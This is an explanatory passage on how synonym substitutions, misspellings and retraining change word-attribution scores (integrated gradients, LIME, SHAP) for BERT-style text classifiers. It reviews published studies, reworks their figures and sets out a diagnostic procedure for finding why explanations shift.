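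## Measuring how far word substitutions move the scores

Several studies have replaced a few words of a text with synonyms, kept the edits that did not change the predicted label, and measured how much the attribution changed. Most of them search for the replacements that change the attribution most, so an ordinary rewording usually has a smaller effect than their main figures suggest.

### How the test works

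The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Compute the attribution for the original text and decide which words to replace first. Sinha and colleagues start with the words whose removal changes the prediction most, and Ivankay and colleagues with those whose removal changes the attribution most.

2. Propose replacements for the first word. Both groups take its nearest neighbours (50 and 15 respectively) in a set of word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

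3. Discard any replacement that changes the predicted label or the part of speech. Some tests also use a sentence encoder, a network that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, and discard edits that move the vector too far.

4. Recompute the attribution for each remaining candidate and keep the candidate that changes it most.

5. Go on to the next word, and stop once a set share of the words has changed.

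The control makes random choices among replacements that pass the same kinds of checks.

The search chooses a replacement for one word before moving to the next. To make three swaps in the earlier 20-word sentence, it tries only about 30 of the 1.16 million possible versions, so the true maximum may be larger than the one reported.

### A drop of 20%, and how much of it is random

Sinha and colleagues tested integrated gradients and LIME on short film reviews (SST-2), news items (AG News) and long film reviews (IMDB), using at most 500 texts from each. Their classifiers were DistilBERT, RoBERTa and a BERT model they trained on adversarial examples. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the original and new scores when less than 10% of the words changed. The first number in each cell is for searched replacements and the second is for random ones.

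| | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | Adversarially trained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, SST-2 | 0.65 / 0.80 | 0.64 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, AG News | 0.81 / 0.86 | 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.38 / 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients, IMDB | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.45 / 0.55 |
| LIME, SST-2 | 0.64 / 0.79 | 0.59 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.72 |
| LIME, AG News | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.58 / 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.72 |

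The abstract reports a drop of over 20% in rank correlation. That drop is measured from 1, the correlation of an attribution with itself, and random synonyms cause much of it. For DistilBERT and integrated gradients, random replacements account for 0.20 of the 0.35 drop on SST-2 and 0.29 of the 0.31 drop on IMDB. The search therefore adds 0.15 to the drop on SST-2's short reviews but only 0.02 on IMDB's long ones.

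The difference between searched and random replacements is also smaller when measured by overlap in the top-scoring half of the words. For DistilBERT on SST-2, the top half before and after replacement overlapped by 77% for searched replacements and 81% for random ones, compared with 50% expected by chance. The search mostly changes how words rank within each half and moves few of them between halves.

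Correlations fall further as more words change. With 40% to 50% of the words replaced, the SST-2 correlations for DistilBERT are 0.31 for the search and 0.47 for the control. However, some of the decline may come from sentence length, because the percentage groups don't contain the same sentences. Replacing one word changes less than 10% of a sentence only if the sentence has more than ten words, so shorter sentences appear only in the higher percentage groups.

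Sinha and colleagues included the adversarially trained BERT to find out whether a classifier with more robust predictions also has more stable attributions. With integrated gradients, its attributions were the least stable of the three models on all three datasets, even under random replacements. With LIME on news, they were the most stable. The comparison has no ordinary BERT, so it can't separate the effect of adversarial training from differences between BERT and the other two models, but it does show that more robust predictions don't guarantee stable attributions.

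### Five datasets and six architectures

*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* covers more models. Ivankay and colleagues trained a convolutional network (which reads short windows of words), LSTMs with and without an attention layer, and three transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet). They used news, fake-news articles, Yelp business reviews and two sets of film reviews, with average text lengths of up to 919 words. They attacked saliency and integrated gradients on every model, and attention weights on the four models that have them.

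For every dataset, model and method, the search lowered the correlation more than random replacements did. With saliency and integrated gradients, no architecture was clearly steadier than the rest. Attention weights were steadier in the transformers than in the LSTM with attention, though within BERT the later layers' weights changed more than the earlier layers'.

Ivankay and colleagues also randomised one part of the search at a time. Choosing the words in random order but picking the best synonym for each worked almost as well as the full search. Choosing the words carefully but picking random synonyms was only slightly better than the fully random control. It seems that most words have a synonym that disturbs the heatmap, and that finding it matters more than choosing the right word.

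Replacements found for one model and attribution method also changed the scores for other models and methods. With about 10% of the words changed, some of these transferred replacements lowered the Pearson correlation by roughly 0.4 more than random ones did, though attacking the model directly had a stronger effect. An attacker may not need access to a model during the attack. Ivankay and colleagues counted the most frequent successful replacements on half of the test texts and applied them as a fixed list to the other half, which again lowered the correlations. The list is not very convincing as a set of synonyms, since it replaces "movie" with "cinematographic", "story" with "conte" (French for "tale") and "reuters" with "goldman".

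### Misspellings, deletions and inflections

*Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* reports that small edits that introduce misspellings can disturb up to 86% of explanations. The experiment used integrated gradients, a RoBERTa classifier and 872 sentences from SST-2. It counted an edit as successful if the label stayed the same and the cosine similarity between the scores before and after the edit fell below a threshold.

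| Edit | Average words changed | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 1.8 | 86.0% |
| Synonym | 1.6 | 67.1% |
| Inflection (such as a change of tense) | 2.0 | 39.5% |
| Deletion | 3.0 | 32.1% |

The order of the rows partly reflects which words the experimenters chose. They misspelled the word with the highest score but deleted those with the lowest. If "clever" becomes "clevr", the classifier may no longer recognise it, and a faithful method should then give the misspelled word a lower score.

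That change alone can count as a success. In the invented attribution used earlier, the words in "This film is surprisingly clever" had scores of 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. If misspelling "clever" drops its score from 0.9 to zero and the other four scores stay the same, the cosine similarity is 0.38. In the experiment, most misspelled sentences had a similarity of around 0.4. The experiment also had no random control, so the 86% shows that scores often change when the top word is misspelled, but not that they are unstable elsewhere in the sentence.

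### LIME changes without any edit

In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) measured how much LIME's random sampling changes its results before they tested any edits. They replaced only words that scored below the top ones. The table shows how many of the top words stayed at the top for DistilBERT.

| Texts | No edit | Random replacements | Searched replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
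| Long film reviews (top 5) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Descriptions of symptoms (top 3) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Short texts labelled for gender bias (top 2) | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

On the film reviews, nearly one of the top five words changes on average when LIME is rerun on the same text, and substituting random synonyms does not increase that change. The search lowers the overlap by another 0.08. On the shortest texts, random replacements cause almost all of the drop in overlap. The edit limit was 10% of the words or three swaps, whichever was greater, and three swaps change more than a quarter of an 11-word text.

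Burger and colleagues argue that Sinha and colleagues overestimated LIME's instability by drawing only 500 samples per explanation. Burger and colleagues used 1,500 to 4,500 in their main tests, depending on text length. The random control in Sinha and colleagues' study contains the same sampling noise, so the difference between search and control is a safer measure of the substitutions' effect than the raw correlation.

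Even that difference is biased, because the search keeps whichever candidate appears to change the scores most. If 50 candidates all have the same true effect and LIME adds random error to each measurement, the largest result will exceed the true effect by about 2.2 standard deviations of that error on average. Running LIME again on the chosen text with a new random seed and reporting the second result corrects this. Integrated gradients doesn't have this problem, since it gives the same scores every time for a fixed model and baseline.

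### Dividing by the size of the edit

A large change in the scores is more worrying after a tiny edit than after a big one. In their later study, Ivankay and colleagues therefore divide the change in the attribution by the change in the text. For a text s, the measure is

k(s) = max over edited texts s̃ of d(A(s̃), A(s)) / dₛ(s̃, s)

where A is the attribution, d is the distance between two attributions and dₛ is the distance between two texts. Only edits that keep the label count. The idea comes from the Lipschitz constant in mathematics, which is the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. A high k means that the attribution is fragile.

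The distance d between two attributions can be computed as (1 − r)/2, where r is their Pearson correlation, so identical attributions have a distance of 0 and exactly opposite ones a distance of 1. The distance between two texts can be computed as 1 minus the sentence encoder's similarity score. One published example replaces "press" with "hit" in "press the delete key", and another replaces it with "newspaper".

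| Replacement | Pearson correlation | Change in scores | Text similarity | Change in text | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hit" | −0.05 | 0.525 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 26 |
| "newspaper" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.0 |

The paper gives 30 and 1.1, and rounding can explain the differences. Its formula also halves the distance between texts, which would double both results, but the published values fit the version without halving. By this measure, the sensible synonym is far stronger evidence of fragility than the nonsensical one.

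When two texts are nearly identical, rounding their similarity can change k a lot. A rounded similarity of 0.98 could be anything from 0.975 to 0.985, so k for "hit" could be anywhere from 21 to 35. k can also be high when an edit barely changes the heatmap. An edit with a similarity of 0.99 and a heatmap correlation of 0.90 has a k of 5, five times the value for "newspaper", which changed the heatmap much more. Anyone reporting k should also give its two parts.

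The published values are also not quite the maximum in the definition, because the algorithm selects the replacement that changes the attribution most, regardless of how much it changes the text. An edit that changes the attribution less but is much more similar to the original text could have a larger k.

### Does the edited text still mean the same?

"Newspaper the delete key", with "newspaper" substituted for "press", passed the automatic checks in the first Ivankay study's attack. Its similarity of 0.80 would also pass the 0.5 threshold that Sinha and colleagues set for their sentence encoder. Checking each word separately doesn't help much either, because "newspaper" is a synonym of "press" in one of its noun senses.

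Other published replacements change facts. In one news item, "rumsfeld" became "clinton", and the correlation between the attributions before and after the change was −0.07. The new story is about a different politician, so some change in the scores is legitimate. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a review's "often affecting journey" became an "often afflicted rook".

The later Ivankay study takes its replacements from DistilBERT's predictions for a hidden word. This makes the edited texts more fluent, but a word can fit the sentence and still mean something else. In a sports story, "ben vs. the streak" became "ben vs. the steelers", which sets the quarterback Ben Roethlisberger against his own team, yet the similarity score was 0.97. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* tried BERT for the same purpose and rejected it because its suggestions were often unrelated to the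 original word.

The more words the search replaces, the worse the text becomes. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) shows successive versions of a patient's description of headaches. The first swap changes "pain relievers" to "agony relievers". In the last version, the patient has been "assuming headaches" and the relievers "don't appears to aiding much". In Sinha and colleagues' experiments with DistilBERT, the search raised the perplexity of the SST-2 sentences (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts them) from 131 to about 286.

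Some replacements do preserve the meaning. In another description of symptoms, Burger and colleagues (2023) changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The predicted illness stayed the same, but the word "joint" in "joint pain" fell from third place to eleventh. Examples like this are good evidence that LIME's ranking can change after a harmless edit, at least when the fall is larger than a second run on the original text would produce. The averages combine these examples with edits like "rook", and it is hard to tell in what proportion unless people read the edited texts.

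### Does the output stay the same?

In this series from Sinha and colleagues, DistilBERT's label never changes. The last column is the shift in the scores' centre of mass, measured in word positions.

| Text | Probability of negative | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| a sometimes tedious film | 0.98 | 0 |
| a sometimes exasperating film | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| a sometimes exasperating flick | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| a occasionally exasperating flick | 0.57 | 0.95 |

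After three swaps, the classifier is almost undecided, with the negative logit only 0.3 above the positive one, down from 3.9. A method whose scores add up to the output therefore has far less to distribute among the words, so the last row is weak evidence that the attribution is fragile.

The second row is much better evidence because one reasonable synonym caused most of the shift, while the probability fell by only 0.01. Stopping the test after that substitution would make the argument stronger, even though the headline number would be smaller.

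DistilBERT's average confidence on SST-2 fell from 0.97 to 0.82 over four swaps, so this kind of drift is common. RoBERTa's average stayed at 0.98, but its scores were about as unstable as DistilBERT's, so falling confidence can't explain its results. RoBERTa's predictions may still have come to depend on different words. The simplest improvement is to reject edits that move the logit difference by more than a small amount, as well as those that change the label.

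### What counts as a changed explanation

The choice of similarity measure alone can determine whether an attack counts as successful. In the 2025 study, Burger and colleagues attacked LIME explanations of one DistilBERT classifier using nine similarity measures, and counted an attack as successful once similarity fell to a set threshold. With the threshold at 50%, success rates on symptom descriptions ranged from 2% to 100% depending on the measure. The table gives the success rates for four of the measures, before and after the researchers began counting a synonym as a near match for the word it replaced.

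| Measure | Successful | With synonyms as near matches |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard index | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 92% | 0% |
| Rank-biased overlap | 24% | 24% |

The Jaccard index divides the number of words that two lists share by the number of distinct words across both. If an edit replaces two of the top five words with synonyms but leaves every score unchanged, the lists share three of seven distinct words. Their similarity is then 43%, and the edit counts as a successful attack. Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each word has moved, has a similar problem with words that are missing from one list. Rank-biased overlap averages the top-1 overlap, the top-2 overlap and so on, giving more weight to the shortest lists, so swapping less important words affects it less.

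The near-match rates probably exaggerate the effect of the correction, because Burger and colleagues recalculated similarity for edits that had been found using the original measures. A new search using the corrected measure might have found more successful edits.

Sinha and Ivankay avoid the naming problem by comparing scores position by position, so they match the score for "exasperating" with the score for "tedious", the word it replaced. But this still counts the substituted word's score, so comparing only the unchanged words would be better.

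The averages in the two studies aren't comparable either. Sinha and colleagues use Spearman correlations and set negative values to zero, arguing that negative values make no sense for differences in rank. Ivankay and colleagues use mainly Pearson correlations and keep the negative values. If four texts have correlations of 0.9, 0.5, −0.2 and −0.6, the average is 0.15 with the negative values kept and 0.35 with them set to zero. Setting them to zero makes the attack look weaker and treats a reversed ranking as no worse than an unrelated one.

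Clipping also raises the average Spearman correlation between unrelated rankings of five words from zero to 0.21. Even without clipping, the correlation is noisy for short texts. Its standard deviation for unrelated rankings is 0.5 with five words and 0.23 with 20. Swapping the highest- and lowest-ranked of five words lowers the correlation from 1 to −0.6. Sinha and colleagues removed texts of one or two words for this reason, but many of the remaining sentences are still short enough for a single swap to dominate the result.

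### The worst edit and the typical edit

The search is the better guide when the worst case matters, such as when someone could rewrite a post to hide the reason a moderation system flagged it. A doctor who wants to know whether a heatmap would look the same had the patient chosen other words should find the random control more useful, because it is closer to the typical case. Burger and colleagues found in 2023 that some documents were much easier to manipulate than others, so neither number is a good guide to a particular text, and percentiles across texts would be more informative than an average.

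Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, propose searching for the fewest word swaps that change the scores by a fixed amount, rather than for the largest change within a limit on edits. The search can then stop when it reaches that amount, before the text becomes too garbled. They also avoid replacing the top-ranked words, because replacing one of them, even with a direct synonym, can drastically change the measured similarity.

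The number of swaps doesn't measure their quality. In an example about playing tennis near some dogs, four swaps reduced the similarity of the LIME explanations to 26.5%, and a single swap reduced it to 28.9%. The single swap turned "play tennis" into "toy tennis" and raised the weight of "tennis" from 0.04 to 3.04. The strange phrase may have made the classifier rely more on "tennis", so the increase may not be the serious failure it appears to be. The four-swap version contains the same phrase.

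### Newer models and prompted classifiers

The numbers above still apply to the models that produced them, and it is reasonable to expect similar instability in a BERT or RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned today, since it starts from the same published weights. The amount will vary with the data and the training run. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) tested such models with paraphrases instead of a search. It used SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values, to compute a stability score separately for original and paraphrased texts. On SST-2 test sentences, paraphrasing lowered the score by 14% for BERT and 10% for RoBERTa. These declines are modest, which is consistent with the milder edits, but they can't be converted into a correlation between two heatmaps.

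The recent evidence for generative models is less direct. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) rewrites active sentences as passive ones, matches the tokens in the two versions and computes the Spearman correlation between their scores. On Microsoft's Phi-3 medium, its own method had the highest correlation of those compared. Most of the words stay the same in this kind of edit, so it's easier to preserve the meaning than with synonyms. However, the task was answering questions about why people in short stories did things, not classification.

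*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) identifies the user messages and passages responsible for a language model's unsafe answer in a conversation. Paraphrasing the user's messages lowered the F1 score for picking out the right messages from 61.9 to 46.9, but lowered the score for exact passages only from 91.4 to 88.0. Both scores measure agreement with labels, so the drops show that the attribution became less accurate but don't measure how far the word scores moved.

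None of these three studies repeats the synonym test on a language model prompted to classify a text, so the correlations measured on BERT-sized models are a poor basis for predicting what such a classifier would do. The same procedure can be used on a prompted model if the comparison covers only the words of the text being classified. Otherwise, large, steady scores for the unchanged instructions would raise the correlation.

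## Finding out why the scores changed after an edit

The heatmaps from before and after an edit can have a low correlation for several reasons, and the correlation alone doesn't show which one applies. The edit may have changed the output that the scores explain, the words that the classifier relies on, or the meaning of the text. The attribution method may also have added errors. The cause matters because a developer might retrain a classifier that relies on different words after an edit, but would replace a faulty attribution method.

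### If the label flipped

Attribution software often explains whichever class the model predicts, so if an edit changes the predicted class, the scores before and after the edit explain different classes. Suppose a linear classifier adds up the strengths of the words to get the positive logit minus the negative logit. "Clever" adds 1.0, "slow" adds −0.9 and "film" adds 0, so the difference is 0.1 and the label is positive. Replacing "slow" with "sluggish" (−1.2) changes the difference to −0.2 and the label to negative.

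| Text and output explained | clever | slow or sluggish | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, predicted class (positive) | 1.0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Edited, predicted class (negative) | −1.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Edited, positive class | 1.0 | −1.2 | 0 |

The Pearson correlation between the first two rows is −0.997, although the classifier treats "clever" exactly as before. Between the first and third rows it is 0.997. Attributions that explain different classes should differ, so the difference is not evidence against the method. To compare them, the analyst should explain the same logit difference for both texts, then investigate any large change that remains as they would if the label had stayed the same.

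### The assumption behind stability tests

If the label stays the same, there are three ways to interpret a large change in the scores. The model may have produced the label for different reasons, which Chen and Ji regard as a weakness in the model. The attribution method may be unreliable. Or both the model and the method may be sound, because similar inputs need not have similar explanations.

The view that the method is unreliable rests on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the Prediction Assumption, which holds that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. It is plausible that similar reasoning leads to similar decisions, but a stability test depends on the converse, that similar decisions come from similar reasoning. The converse fails if a model can reach the same decision in two ways, because a faithful method then has to give a different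 explanation for each.

Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to make explicit an assumption researchers were already relying on. They didn't endorse it, and they left the debate about its merits to later work. They also note that the assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, since one counterexample is enough to disprove it, while a proof might require checking every possible input.

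### Evidence that the model changes its reasons

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reject the claim that if a model's label stays the same after an edit, its reasoning must have stayed the same too. They point out that with two classes, even a model that reasoned at random would repeat its label half the time.

The reliability of attribution methods was in dispute, so Ju and colleagues needed a way to observe a change of reasoning without using one. They built a classifier with two stages. The first stage selects some of the words in the text, about 20% for film reviews (SST-2). The second stage receives only those words and assigns the label. The researchers then searched for synonym swaps that changed the selection as much as possible without changing the label.

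With 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the reviews shared no selected words with the original, even counting synonyms as the same word, and the average F1 similarity between the selections was 0.32. With 20% replaced, the figures were 50.5% and 0.18. For comparison, two random selections of four words from a 19-word sentence, about the average length in SST-2, share no words 35% of the time and have an average F1 of 0.21. The search could therefore make the selections about as different as random ones.

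This is strong evidence that a classifier can keep its label while using different words. It is weaker evidence about how often ordinary classifiers do so, because Ju and colleagues searched for the worst edits and had no random control. Their classifier also has to either select or reject each word, so a slight change in how it weighs the words can replace one with another. BERT normally has access to all the words and can shift its reliance on them gradually. Even in the two-stage model, the first stage reads the whole review, so words that it doesn't pass on may still affect the label.

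Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to test the attribution methods separately from the model. They left the text unchanged and added random noise to the output probabilities used by LIME and two methods for estimating Shapley values. The word rankings didn't change at any noise level. When they added noise to the word embeddings instead, the rankings changed more as the noise increased. They concluded that the model was more likely than the methods to be the main source of the instability.

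However, the first result may follow from the way they added the noise. Their formula turns a probability p into

(p + ε) / (1 + E)

where ε is the noise for that class and E is the total noise for all classes. Suppose the same noise applies to every reduced version of the text. With ε = 0.1 and E = 0.25, outputs of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.80 and 0.56, and the difference between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.24. Every other difference shrinks by the same factor. Shapley values are averages of such differences, so their order can't change, and LIME's order can't change either if its linear model has an intercept. Fresh noise for each version would be a real test, but its standard deviation would be between 0.5 and 1 at the levels they used, and noise that large would almost certainly disturb the rankings. The unchanged rankings therefore don't show that the methods are reliable.

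Tang and colleagues also simulated LIME's calculation and measured its condition number, which indicates how much small errors in the outputs can grow in the scores. For 20-word sentences, it stayed below 7 in all 500 simulations, well under 30, the level they treat as a sign of trouble. This is better evidence for LIME, though a factor of 7 could still turn a 2% error into about 14%. They didn't test any gradient methods.

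If the model caused the scores to change, a steadier attribution method won't fix the problem. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), a study of image recognition, makes this point about methods that make explanations more consistent without changing the model. The heatmaps may agree better, but the model still relies on the same evidence.

### The case against the method

A practical argument for the opposite view is that a moderator usually sees one heatmap for one wording of a comment, and can't generalize from it if a trivial rewording would have changed which words were highlighted.

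*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) turns this expectation into axioms for how explanations should behave under small, non-adversarial changes. One axiom requires that when two features carry the same information, their explanations converge instead of shifting importance from one feature to the other. This requirement is reasonable for finding out what evidence a text contains, but less suitable for finding out which word currently determines the output.

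*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020) lists three possible reasons for unstable raw-gradient scores. The model may be unstable, the gradient may describe too small a region around the input, or the model may be too complicated for a linear approximation. Only the first is a fault in the model, while the other two are limits of the gradient as an explanation and can apply even when the software computes the gradient perfectly.

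A method can also be unreliable in the narrower sense that its computed scores differ from the values given by its own definition, as when LIME uses too few samples or integrated gradients uses too few steps. An analyst can detect these errors without deciding what counts as the model's reasoning.

### A model that uses the stronger of two words

Suppose a classifier outputs the larger of two word strengths, like the earlier function max(x₁, x₂). It outputs 1.0 for "superb" (1.0) and "moving" (0.9). Replacing "superb" with "terrific" (0.8) lowers the output only to 0.9. Here are the attribution scores, with zero as the baseline.

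| Method | "superb", "moving" | "terrific", "moving" | First word's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.0, 0 | 0, 0.9 | 100% → 0% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.0, 0 | 0, 0.9 | 100% → 0% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.1 | 100% → 0% |
| Shapley values | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.50 | 55% → 44% |

All the scores are correct, but the methods measure different things. Gradient × input gives all the credit to the word that currently sets the output. Leave-one-out measures how much the output would drop without a word. For "superb", the drop is only 0.1 because the other word is almost as strong. Shapley values give "superb" 0.55, the average of the 1.0 it contributes when added first and the 0.1 it contributes when added second.

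The software's display also affects how large the change looks. No leave-one-out score changes by more than 0.1, but a heatmap that scales its colours to the highest score would show a complete reversal. The Shapley heatmap would hardly change, although its top word also changes.

Whether the model's reasoning changed depends on what "reasoning" means. The model applies the same rule to both texts, which is to take the stronger word, but "superb" set the output before the edit and "moving" sets it afterwards. If "reasoning" means the rule, it stayed the same, and the first three methods seem to fail the Prediction Assumption. If it means the word that determined the output, it changed, and their scores correctly reflected the change. An analyst should therefore decide which of the two the scores are supposed to describe before calling the change in scores a fault.

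The example is simple, but real classifiers can behave the same way. Convolutional text classifiers commonly keep only the strongest response to each pattern they detect, so replacing a word with a synonym that produces a slightly weaker response can move all of a pattern's credit to another part of the sentence.

### Different explanations from retrained models

Attributions can also change when the text stays the same but the model changes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the Model Assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions.

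In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021), Zafar, Donini and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of the layers on top of a pretrained encoder. They used four encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) and four datasets (financial headlines, short film reviews, long film reviews, and biographies labelled by profession). The two models in a pair gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of the test texts, and the researchers compared explanations only for those texts.

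The table shows the average Jaccard index for the top 25% of tokens. The last column compares a trained model with a copy whose top layers have random weights.

| Method | Two trained models | Trained model and random top layers |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

The Jaccard index makes the disagreement look larger than top-k overlap does. An index of 56% means that the lists share about 72% of their tokens, and 68% means about 81%, so most of the top tokens stay the same after retraining. Two random lists would have an index of about 14%. Individual texts vary widely. For a positive review that called a film a "deftly wrought suspense yarn", the two models shared only "at" and "yarn" among their top six tokens. For another positive review, their top tokens were identical.

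These differences show that the methods are unfaithful only if the two models reason alike, and agreement on labels doesn't establish that. If "superb" and "moving" usually appear together in the training data, one model can learn to rely mainly on "superb" and the other on "moving", and both will give nearly all reviews the same label. Zafar and colleagues themselves suggest redundancy in the text as a possible cause. The Model Assumption has the same weakness as the Prediction Assumption, because different reasoning can produce the same outputs.

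The last column looks more damaging, since three of the methods give almost the same top tokens for a model with random top layers as for a trained one. Much of this agreement could arise because the gradients pass back through the encoder, which is the same in both models. Zafar and colleagues randomised only the layers above it. Even so, a user can't take a sensible-looking saliency map as evidence of what the model learned about the task. SHAP distinguishes the two models much better.

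A test of word substitutions should use the same trained model before and after the edit. Retraining the classifier between two heatmaps is likely to change some of the top words even if the text stays the same.

### Stability differs by method and by model

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, define stability more strictly than most substitution tests do. A synonym swap must preserve the predicted label and keep the output score within a set distance of the original. Among the swaps that meet both conditions, the test searches for the lowest Spearman correlation between the word-importance rankings before and after the swap, so a higher result means a more stable method. Kiourti and colleagues set a similar limit on score changes for images.

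Sensitivity is the smallest change to the embeddings of the top-ranked words that flips the prediction. A low value means the attribution method has found words whose embeddings strongly affect the label. Unlike comprehensiveness, this test leaves every word in place.

Yin and colleagues used 200 test texts per dataset and averaged the results over three training runs. These are the results for SST-2.

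| Method | Comprehensiveness, BERT (higher is better) | Sensitivity, BERT (lower is better) | Stability, BERT | Stability, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.202 | 0.853 | −0.343 | −0.316 |
| Saliency | 0.371 | 0.546 | 0.850 | 0.860 |
| Gradient × input | 0.257 | 0.814 | 0.336 | 0.692 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.711 | 0.729 | 0.767 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.498 | 0.655 | 0.604 | 0.756 |
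| LIME | 0.562 | 0.626 | 0.458 | 0.563 |

Stability depends on both the attribution method and the model. On BERT, it ranges from 0.336 to 0.850 across the established methods, and gradient × input is about twice as stable on the LSTM as on BERT. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that further analysis is needed to determine whether the method or the model caused a low score.

Random scores show how much the search itself lowers the correlation. Fresh random rankings have an average correlation of zero, but the search keeps the lowest correlation it finds, which brings the average down to −0.343. The search can also pick out low correlations caused by LIME's sampling error, which may partly explain LIME's low results, including a stability of only 0.002 on Yelp reviews.

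High stability isn't evidence of faithfulness either. A method that always ranked words by their position in the sentence would have a perfect stability score of 1.0 but reveal nothing about the model. LIME has the highest comprehensiveness in the table but the second-lowest stability of the established methods. The sensitivity results also favour methods that resemble the test. Yin and colleagues measure sensitivity with a gradient-guided attack, and the best scores on SST-2 came from their own method, which ranks words by how far such an attack moves their embeddings.

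### A diagnostic procedure

The following steps help find why the scores changed for one classifier and one edited text. They assume that you have explained the same logit or logit difference for both texts and are comparing the scores of only the words that the edit left alone. It also helps to first ask a few people whether the edit preserved the meaning, because a change of meaning, such as from "rumsfeld" to "clinton", may be enough to explain the new scores. Ju and colleagues also recommend leaving out low-confidence predictions, because the model's reasoning is likely to be less consistent for them.

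1. **Repeat the calculation.** Run LIME or sampled Shapley values several times on each text with new random seeds, then increase the number of samples. For integrated gradients, increase the number of steps until the scores add up correctly. If the two texts differ no more than repeated runs on one text do, there is no evidence that the edit changed anything. If the difference remains, random error and too few steps are not the cause. Stable scores can still be wrong in other ways.

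2. **Compare the edit with harmless ones.** Make several changes that shouldn't matter, such as "this film" for "the film", and some random synonym swaps. Use edits of about the same size that move the output by about the same amount. If they change the scores just as much, the attribution is generally unsteady around this text, and the change needs no explanation specific to the edit. If they change the scores much less, general unsteadiness is an unlikely explanation.

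3. **Compare methods.** Use at least one gradient method, leave-one-out and Shapley values. If only one method changes, the others rule out a change that every reasonable attribution would detect, but they don't show that the odd one out is wrong. If all of them change, a quirk of a single method is unlikely. The agreement doesn't prove that the model follows a new rule, since all four methods in the two-word example changed their top word while the rule stayed the same.

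4. **Delete the newly highlighted word from both texts.** In the two-word example, that word is "moving".

| First word | With "moving" | Without "moving" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| terrific | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The drop grows from 0 to 0.1 after the edit, so the output now depends more on "moving", and the change in scores is not entirely an artifact of the attribution method. Equal drops would have meant that the effect of deleting that word alone had not changed. The method could then be wrong, or it could be measuring something else, such as a word's effect in combination with others. Deleting the word together with other strong words is a way to check for redundancy.

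Deleting a word can't independently confirm its leave-one-out score, because leave-one-out also deletes the word. Ju and colleagues could make any one of three attribution methods come first in a comparison by changing only how the test removed or replaced words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) similarly treats such tests as measures of sensitivity to one specified change. It is therefore worth repeating the step with a neutral word in place of the deleted one.

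5. **Run the same test on a linear model.** Train a simple classifier that adds up one weight per word, and give it the same two texts. With a zero baseline, gradient × input, integrated gradients, leave-one-out and Shapley values should all give each word its own contribution to the logit. The scores of the unedited words should stay exactly the same, apart from sampling error. If they don't, the software or the set-up has a fault, such as mismatched words. If they do, that rules out faults that would also appear in a model without interactions, but the method may still handle interactions badly.

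For this last test, it is better to explain the logit than the probability. A linear model might give "superb" a weight of 2 and "moving" a weight of 1. Deleting "moving" then lowers the probability from 0.953 to 0.881, a drop of 0.072. If a synonym with a weight of 1 replaces "superb", deleting "moving" lowers the probability from 0.881 to 0.731, a drop of 0.150. The score for "moving" has roughly doubled although its weight is the same, because the same change in the logit changes the probability more when the model is less certain. On the logit scale, the drop is 1 both times.

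## Training and smoothing for steadier scores

When a harmless edit to the text changes the importance scores, a developer can retrain the classifier, or average the scores over many versions of the text if the classifier has to stay as it is. Either approach can make the scores steadier without making them more accurate.

### The same label for the same reasons

Chen and Ji want a classifier to give a text and its edited version the same label for the same reasons. In their example of three models, only model C does so. Model B labels the first edited review correctly but switches from relying on "clever" to relying on the neutral word "cinema". It mislabels the second review after "pesky" replaces "dull", because it doesn't treat those two words as equally important.

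Ordinary adversarial training adds edited texts to the training data with their original labels. Model B already labels the first edited review correctly, so that review gives it little error to learn from. Chen and Ji therefore add a training signal for the words as well as the label.

### How FLAT works

Their method is called FLAT, for feature-level adversarial training.

1. Train a classifier normally, attack it with synonym swaps, and collect the edited texts.
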